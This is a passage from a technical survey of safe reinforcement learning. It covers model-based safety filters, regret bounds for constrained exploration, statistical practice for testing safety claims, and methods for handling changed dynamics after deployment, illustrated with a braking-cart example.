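In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train their filter entirely inside a learned ensemble model. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, requires only a definition of failure and some initial data. The filter must avoid both failures and state-action pairs where the ensemble is too uncertain.

If the cart's data include no braking harder than 0.3, the filter must keep the cart in states from which gentle braking is enough. As the agent collects data within those limits, the model becomes reliable in more situations and the next filter can be less strict.

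For each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary and allows those on one side. A vector $u$ of length less than 1 encodes the boundary. The vector's direction determines which side is safe, and a longer vector forbids more actions. For the cart, $u = -0.75$ allows accelerations from −1 to −0.5, which is the correct set at $p = 0.6$ and speed 0.8 with full-strength brakes.

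During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in the region that is both safe and well understood, and a large penalty for leaving it. A small additional penalty on the length of $u$ discourages unnecessary restrictions.

Eisele and colleagues report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established methods on a pole-balancing task and a simulated walking robot, with equal or better task performance. They do not guarantee safety under the real dynamics, because the filter's safety depends on the model being accurate wherever it appears certain. If all members of the ensemble make the same mistake, the model would appear certain despite the error.

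#### CAPSULE

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns the dynamics before the agent starts. It fits an ensemble of control-affine models to one million recorded transitions and then keeps the models fixed. During training, a barrier filter corrects each action and leaves a margin for model error. If no action satisfies the barrier condition, the filter permits a small, heavily penalized violation.

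The margin can be too small where data is scarce, because it is proportional to the average of the models' noise estimates and doesn't account for how much the models disagree. Noise estimates describe randomness in the data, while disagreement suggests a lack of data. Suppose five models of the cart were trained only on gentle braking, and their estimates for full braking range from 0.4 to 1.0. If each model estimates little noise, the margin will be small even though nobody knows how well the cart can stop.

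The filter also subtracts the margin from the predicted state before it evaluates the barrier. This is cautious only if lower state values are less safe. With a speed limit, for example, the natural barrier is the limit minus the speed, so subtracting the margin from the predicted speed would make the state look safer than predicted.

Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated robots with speed limits, using five seeds and one million training steps. It had fewer violations than three standard methods in every task, but it did not eliminate them. One of the standard methods earned more reward on two of the robots but broke the speed limit far more often. The recorded dataset was as large as all of the later training, so any violations made while collecting it could matter as much as those in the tests.

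#### What each method starts with

The practical versions of these methods differ greatly in what they need before safe learning can begin.

| Method | Starting knowledge in the tests | Safety during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | rough model and a policy that is safe near the goal | no falls |
| ActSafe, with images | 200,000 steps in which safety did not count | far fewer violations than competitors |
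| SOOPER | cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data | mean cost within budget |
| SBSRL, race car | 25,000 real transitions from a safe policy | mean cost within budget |
| Dyna-SAuR | definition of failure and initial data | at least 100 times fewer failures |
| CAPSULE | one million recorded transitions | fewer violations than competitors |

SOOPER has the strongest support for use on a real machine with a usable simulator, because it improved a simulator-trained policy on hardware while staying within its cost budget. None of the hardware tests shows that a learning agent can avoid every contact. SOOPER and SBSRL also assume that someone returns the machine to a starting state after each run, and a designer has to make that step safe too.

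### How much data safe learning needs

The theory is most precise for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can estimate the dynamics by counting transitions. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with a budget on expected cost. The agent starts with a safe policy whose known expected cost, $d_b$, is below the budget $d$.

DOPE adds a penalty to the estimated cost of every state-action pair, and the penalty is larger for pairs the agent has rarely tried. This keeps exploration safe but also discourages it. To compensate, DOPE adds a reward bonus for rarely tried pairs and plans with the most favorable plausible dynamics.

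With high probability, every policy DOPE runs meets the budget. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret after $K$ runs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H^3}{d - d_b}\;|S|\sqrt{|A|\,K},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per run, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For OptCMDP, an earlier method that may exceed the budget while learning, the bound is $H^2 |S|\sqrt{|A| K}$. The requirement to stay safe therefore multiplies the bound by $H/(d-d_b)$.

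In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per run, where each step earns at most 1, no policy can lose more than 10 per run. A regret bound is therefore informative only once it falls below 10 per run. The table shows roughly how many runs this takes, ignoring constants and logarithms. OptPess-LP is the method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues for agents with a safe starting policy.

| Method | Within budget while learning | Margin $d - d_b = 1$ | Margin $d - d_b = 0.5$ |
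|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | no | 4 million | 4 million |
| DOPE | yes | 400 million | 1.6 billion |
| OptPess-LP | yes | 40 billion | 160 billion |

These are worst-case figures, and learning can be much faster in practice, but the ranking of the two safe methods seems to hold. In experiments by Bura and colleagues, OptPess-LP was so pessimistic that it kept using the starting policy for long stretches, and DOPE clearly outperformed it.

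A small margin between the starting policy's cost and the budget slows learning because the agent can only rarely try new policies. Suppose the budget is 5, the starting policy has a cost of 4, and the agent wants to try a policy whose worst-case cost is 9. It can do so in one run out of five, chosen at random, because $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 5$. If the starting policy has a cost of 4.9, the agent can try the new policy in only 2.4% of runs, so it collects data on that policy about eight times more slowly.

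In the regret bound for DOPE, halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed for a given average loss. Such regret bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that a small margin must slow every algorithm. But Lu and Yi's lower bound for chance constraints also rises as the margin shrinks, which is evidence that some of the slowdown is unavoidable.

A designer choosing between two safe starting policies should therefore consider more than their returns, because the more cautious one may have a lower return at first but let the agent learn sooner. For the agent to learn, the policy must also visit useful states, or the agent must be able to deviate from it safely. Standing still gives the cart the largest possible margin, but the agent learns about the brakes only when it uses that margin to drive.

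## Testing a claim that a policy is safe and effective

The proofs behind safe exploration don't cover the neural networks people train in practice, so most of the evidence that a trained policy is safe has to come from tests. How much a test proves depends largely on choices the designer makes before the first run.

### The order of a test

The designer should fix the starting states, the length of a run and the random disturbances before looking at any policy, and use them for every policy. If two carts face the same gusts, the wind can't explain a difference between them. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) generates test problems with a known best policy. It also lists what others need to repeat a test, including the distribution of starting states, the disturbances and the settings of the competing methods.

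Policies cannot all be tested from the same starting states if the simulator cannot reproduce them. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) had this problem on one benchmark, so it tested each policy there from a different random set of 200 starting states. It tested its driving policies in 50 fixed traffic scenarios, but these came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how the policies would perform on unfamiliar roads.

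An evaluation should count violations during training separately, including those in the runs that trained any filter or backup policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports how often simulated walking robots fell while learning. A four-legged robot trained with one earlier method at its default setting fell 4,573 times on average.

Returns are comparable only between policies that are about equally safe, and the curve of return against violations makes that comparison possible. A score that combines return and safety can hide a difference in safety. *SB-TRPO* reports a "safe reward", an average return that counts every run with a violation as zero. A policy that earns 100 in 90% of runs and violates the constraint in the rest scores 90, the same as one that earns 90 in every run without a violation. The paper also reports the share of safe runs, which distinguishes the two policies. On the cart,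 where returns are never positive, a violation would raise the safe reward because the run would count as zero.

The designer should then report the results from every training seed. Thousands of test runs measure one policy precisely but don't show what another training run would produce. If all three of three training runs produce safe policies, up to 63% of training runs could still produce unsafe ones, at 95% confidence. If all ten of ten do, that figure falls to 26%.

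*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ten seeds but averaged returns only over the runs that converged. Those averages don't account for the risk that training fails, which a designer who trains once can't rule out in advance. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports the result for each seed and separates variation between training runs from uncertainty about the test tasks.

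Training also saves many versions of a policy, called *checkpoints*, and the designer has to report how they chose one. Suppose three checkpoints each violate the limit in 1% of runs, and the designer tests each one 100 times and reports the safest. The reported checkpoint has a 75% chance of showing no violations. Zhang and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing checkpoints on separate validation runs. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) tested every seed at the same fixed point in training.

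*Safe Score Matching* also tests the learned safety estimate. It measures the *false-safe rate*, which is the share of unsafe states among those the estimate classifies as safe, and *coverage*, which is the share of all states it classifies as safe. If the estimate classifies 3,700 of the cart's 4,096 starting states as safe and 37 of those are unsafe, its false-safe rate is 1% and its coverage is about 90%. Both measures are needed because an estimate can have a false-safe rate of zero if it classifies hardly any states as safe.

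### What Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium measure

Many comparisons in this field use Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, or its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In these benchmarks, simulated robots drive to goals, push boxes or run under a speed limit. Oh and colleagues say both were meant to test whether an agent can learn the best task policy without sacrificing safety during training.

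A policy is usually scored by its average return and average cost after training. These averages can hide rare or severe violations, and they leave out everything that happened during training. The standard tasks also don't test what happens when friction or mass changes, so researchers who study such changes have to add them to the tasks.

Safety-Gymnasium is also slow. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured its peak speeds at 3,000 to 20,000 steps a second. Their own set of similar tasks, which runs on a graphics processor, was 25 to 180 times as fast. They estimate that their full evaluation, which took two weeks, would have taken nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium. This slow speed probably helps explain why so many studies stop at three or five seeds.

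Tomilin and colleagues used the faster simulator to train each method with 20 seeds on their eight easiest tasks, then checked how precisely fewer seeds estimate the mean score. The margin of error at 95% confidence was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

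### Tuning and simple baselines

The same study compared seven safe learning methods with plain PPO, which ignores cost. The simplest of the seven used a fixed penalty. For each difficulty level, the table shows how many of the eight tasks each method completed with a mean cost below the budget of 25. The last column shows how many of the 24 tasks each method had the highest return on, among methods that stayed within the budget. The table omits one method, which tracked the budget differently and was rarely safe.

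| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PID multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| P3O (growing penalty) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

On the easy tasks, the fixed penalty met the budget as often as PPO-Lagrangian and more often than three newer methods, but it failed on most of the harder tasks. A new method should therefore have to beat a fixed penalty on hard tasks. Plain PPO met the budget on two easy tasks, so meeting it there isn't evidence that a safety method works.

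The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. PPO limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered this limit from 0.3 to 0.1, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and P3O on a box-pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. *HASARD* (2025) found that the choice of underlying algorithm had a similar effect. On the easiest level, safety methods built on PPO consistently earned higher returns than the same methods built on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm.

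In *SafeExplorer*, tuning one coefficient of the earlier method for the four-legged robot cut falls from 4,573 to 2,314 and raised reward from 1,977 to 2,513. The paper's own method still did better on both measures, which is more convincing than beating the earlier method at its default settings would have been.

Designers can't assume they know which setting to tune. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied policy learning without safety constraints. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on 54 Atari games, but another setting mattered more on some robot tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving every method a comparable chance to perform well, which may require different settings for each. It also warns that a safe method should be expected to commit fewer violations than unconstrained PPO, and suggests comparisons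 with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a barrier filter and a rule-based controller.

### The statistics of the humanoid trials

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent runs without a violation. The highest violation rate $p$ still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zhang and colleagues tested each humanoid controller in 4,096 runs, for which the limit is about 0.07%, or one violation in about 1,400 runs. Even a controller with no violations in those tests could have had a true violation rate that high.

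In the walking task, the learned filter FAITH and the two strictest settings of the simple filter each had two violations. The 95% interval for the true violation rate is 0.006% to 0.18% in all three cases, so the trial provides no evidence that FAITH is safer. FAITH did have a higher return, at 2,365 compared with 2,182 and 2,094 for the simple filter. The standard error of each difference is about 8, so chance in the test runs can't explain these differences.

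The second-loosest setting of the simple filter had almost the same return as FAITH but 12 violations to FAITH's 2. If both controllers had the same true violation rate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so FAITH seems safer at a similar return. But the simple filter's limit on how fast the robot may approach a protected area was set only to 0, 0.1, 1 and 5. A value between 0.1 and 1 might have come closer to FAITH on both return and violations.

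The second task, in which something pushes the robot at the start, gives a less clear result. FAITH was safe in 85.45% of runs and the best simple filter in 84.52%. For independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8545 \times 0.1455 + 0.8452 \times 0.1548}{4096}} \approx 0.0079,$$

or 0.79 percentage points. The gap of 0.93 points is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. About 12,000 runs per controller would reduce the standard error to half the gap. Falling away from the protected area lowered the return from 115.5 to 80.0, and with a standard error of about 2 that loss is certainly real.

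A paired comparison might settle the safety question without more runs, since the controllers faced the same starting states. The simple filter failed in 38 more runs than FAITH. If only FAITH failed in 100 runs and only the simple filter failed in 138, that gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. If those counts were 400 and 438, it would be about 1.3. The published totals are consistent with either case.

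These calculations cover only random variation between test runs. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many training seeds they used for the humanoid, and the spread they report is also between test runs. Another training run could produce a noticeably safer or more dangerous controller.

### Bounding the error of a learned model

Counting violations treats the machine as a black box. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead check the runs that a learned model predicts, after allowing for the model's error. They combine *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a margin for future ones, with *reachability analysis*, which works out every state the machine might enter. For a finished policy, the check works as follows:

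1. The designer runs the policy from 1,000 random starting states and records how far the model's predictions miss at each step.
2. From these errors, the program calculates margins that should contain a whole new run with 90% probability.
3. For each of 2,000 further starting states, the model predicts a run, and the program widens every predicted state by its margin.
4. A starting state passes if no widened state overlaps the unsafe set at any step.

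With a margin of 0.05, the starting state passes if the model predicts that the cart will stop at 0.93 and fails if it predicts 0.97.

Let $\hat x$ be the share of the $N$ starting states that pass, $\alpha$ the permitted chance that a run leaves its margins, and $\delta$ the chance that the sample of starting states is misleading. The theorem states that the probability of a safe run is at least

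$$\Big(\hat x - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

Ma and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 2{,}000$. With these settings, the method can't certify a probability above $0.970 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 83%, even if every starting state passes.

Counting violations in the same data can give a much tighter bound than the conformal check. If none of the 1,000 runs in the first step contained a violation, the violation rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. The conformal check is more useful during training, because the widened predictions show how close each run comes to the unsafe set. Ma and colleagues train the policy to keep these predictions out of that set, and they lengthen the run as the policy succeeds.

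The approach assumes nothing about the form of the dynamics, which may be random and may change abruptly from one state to the next. But the starting states met in use must come from the same distribution as those in the test, and the policy and dynamics must stay the same after the test. The program must also observe the full state. The theorem assumes 90% coverage from every individual starting state, while standard conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. Subtracting $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$ would fix this, and would lower the bound only slightly when nearly all starting states pass.

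The researchers tested their method in seven simulated settings. On a pole-balancing cart, it certified policies for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the competing methods produced a policy with a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the drone tasks, some competing methods matched its safety by hovering in place, which earned almost no reward. On other tasks, several earned more reward but were much less safe.

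### When the dynamics change after deployment

A test result applies only to the dynamics the test was run under. The best safe policy for the cart stops exactly at the limit, so if the brakes lose 10% of their strength, the cart stops at 1.06. A policy with a perfect test record can therefore violate the limit in every run after modest wear. The designer should repeat the test with weaker brakes, heavier loads and other plausible changes, and report the results for each.

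#### Identifying the change while running

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, let the controller estimate the new dynamics from its latest transitions. Before deployment, they train a set of functions $g_i$ on recorded runs. The prediction for the next state is then a weighted sum,

$$\hat s' = \sum_i b_i\, g_i(s,a),$$

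and the controller finds the weights $b_i$ by a least-squares fit to recent transitions, without retraining a network. For the cart, a single weight could represent braking strength. If full braking for 0.1 units of time lowers the speed by only 0.05, the weight is 0.5.

The task policy receives the weights as an extra input. When the robot comes near a hazard, the policy proposes several actions. The shield predicts the result of each and subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors. The shield then picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that pass, or takes the least bad one if none pass.

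If the margin fails at no more than 2% of steps and a safe action is always available, the theorem limits unsafe steps to 2% in the long run, which still permits 20 in a run of 1,000. The bound rises when safe actions are missing, and the shield normally checks only one or two steps ahead, so it can fail to detect when they will run out. With steps of 0.1, it would not flag the cart at $p = 0.8$ and speed 0.8. Kwon and colleagues also train the policy to avoid actions with high long-term cost, which should make such situations rarer.

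During training, gravity, friction, mass and two other quantities varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests after training used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The combined method had a good balance of return and safety on all four types of task, even though the competing methods received the true values as input. Runs took 5% to 45% longer to compute with the combined method, and it needed a million recorded steps before training began. The evidence comes from three seeds in simulation.

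#### Updating the policy without losing earlier safety

Retraining a policy for new conditions can make it less safe in the old ones. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) discourages this forgetting by penalizing changes to parameters that were important in the old conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested EWC combined with safe learning on a simulated running robot that suffers damage. The combination had a total cost of 393 and a forgetting score of 0.18, compared with 496 and 0.59 for CPO. The difference in forgetting is large, but the costs varied too much to tell which method was safer.

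*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. The designer labels every action that might lead directly to an unsafe state. An algorithm then finds a range for each network parameter such that the network still picks a safe action in every labelled state, whatever combination of values the parameters take within their ranges. For example, if a state has three safe actions, their probabilities only need to add up to more than 3/4. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/4, while every unsafe action has a probability below 1/4. During retraining, the program moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

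The table gives the results on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, after retraining for a new arrangement of holes. All three methods solved the new task with all ten seeds.

| Retraining method | Safe runs on the old task | Return on the old task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | 0.00 |
| EWC | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 |

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task, and only if the policy always takes its most likely action. It requires finitely many states and at least one safe action in each, which rules out problems like the cart, where a violation can become unavoidable. It also doesn't make the policy safe under new dynamics. If the brakes wear out, a previously safe action may become unsafe, and SafeAdapt would keep the policy taking it.

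#### Variables missing from the data

Some changes can't be learned from the recorded data. Suppose the cart's track is wet half the time, which halves its braking, and a human driver brakes at 0.4 when it is dry and at 1 when it is wet. The recordings don't include the state of the track. In these data, braking at 0.4 always gives the full 0.4, because the driver only does it on a dry track. A controller that can't detect the water will also brake at 0.4 when the track is wet and get only 0.2. From speed 0.8, it then needs a distance of 1.6 to stop instead of 0.8. More recordings of the same driver wouldn't correct the error.

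*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) uses methods from causal inference to estimate what would happen if the controller chose the action. One method needs a recorded quantity, such as brake pressure, that carries the entire effect of the action and that the hidden variable doesn't influence. The controller then allows only actions that don't lower the estimated probability of finishing the run safely.

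The researchers simulated a car on a road of varying slipperiness and required at least 80% of ten-step runs to be safe. Their controller met this target, while a barrier filter fitted to the recorded data did not. But they gave their controller an accurate estimate of the safety probabilities, so the test left out the hardest part, which is estimating them. The theory also assumes that, given the visible state, the slipperiness at one step doesn't depend on earlier steps. A road that stays wet for a whole journey would violate that assumption. Where it is safe to do so, a designer can avoid this problem by choosing the braking independently of the road's slipperiness when collecting data.

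### Hardware demonstrations without violation counts

Zhang and colleagues also ran their controller on a physical humanoid, with boxes marking the protected area. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes, and after a hard push it fell away from them. The demonstrations show that the controller runs fast enough on the real robot, at 50 commands a second, and that both behaviours can carry over from simulation.

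The demonstrations don't show how often the policy fails. A robot that violates the limit in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of completing five runs safely. Zhang and colleagues describe the demonstrations as qualitative and acknowledge that they did not measure the effects of sensor noise and delays. SOOPER's race-car trial provides stronger evidence because it reports the measured cost over five seeds.

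To support a claim about the violation rate, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a violation and report every attempt, including those that an operator stopped. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 consecutive runs without a violation to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.
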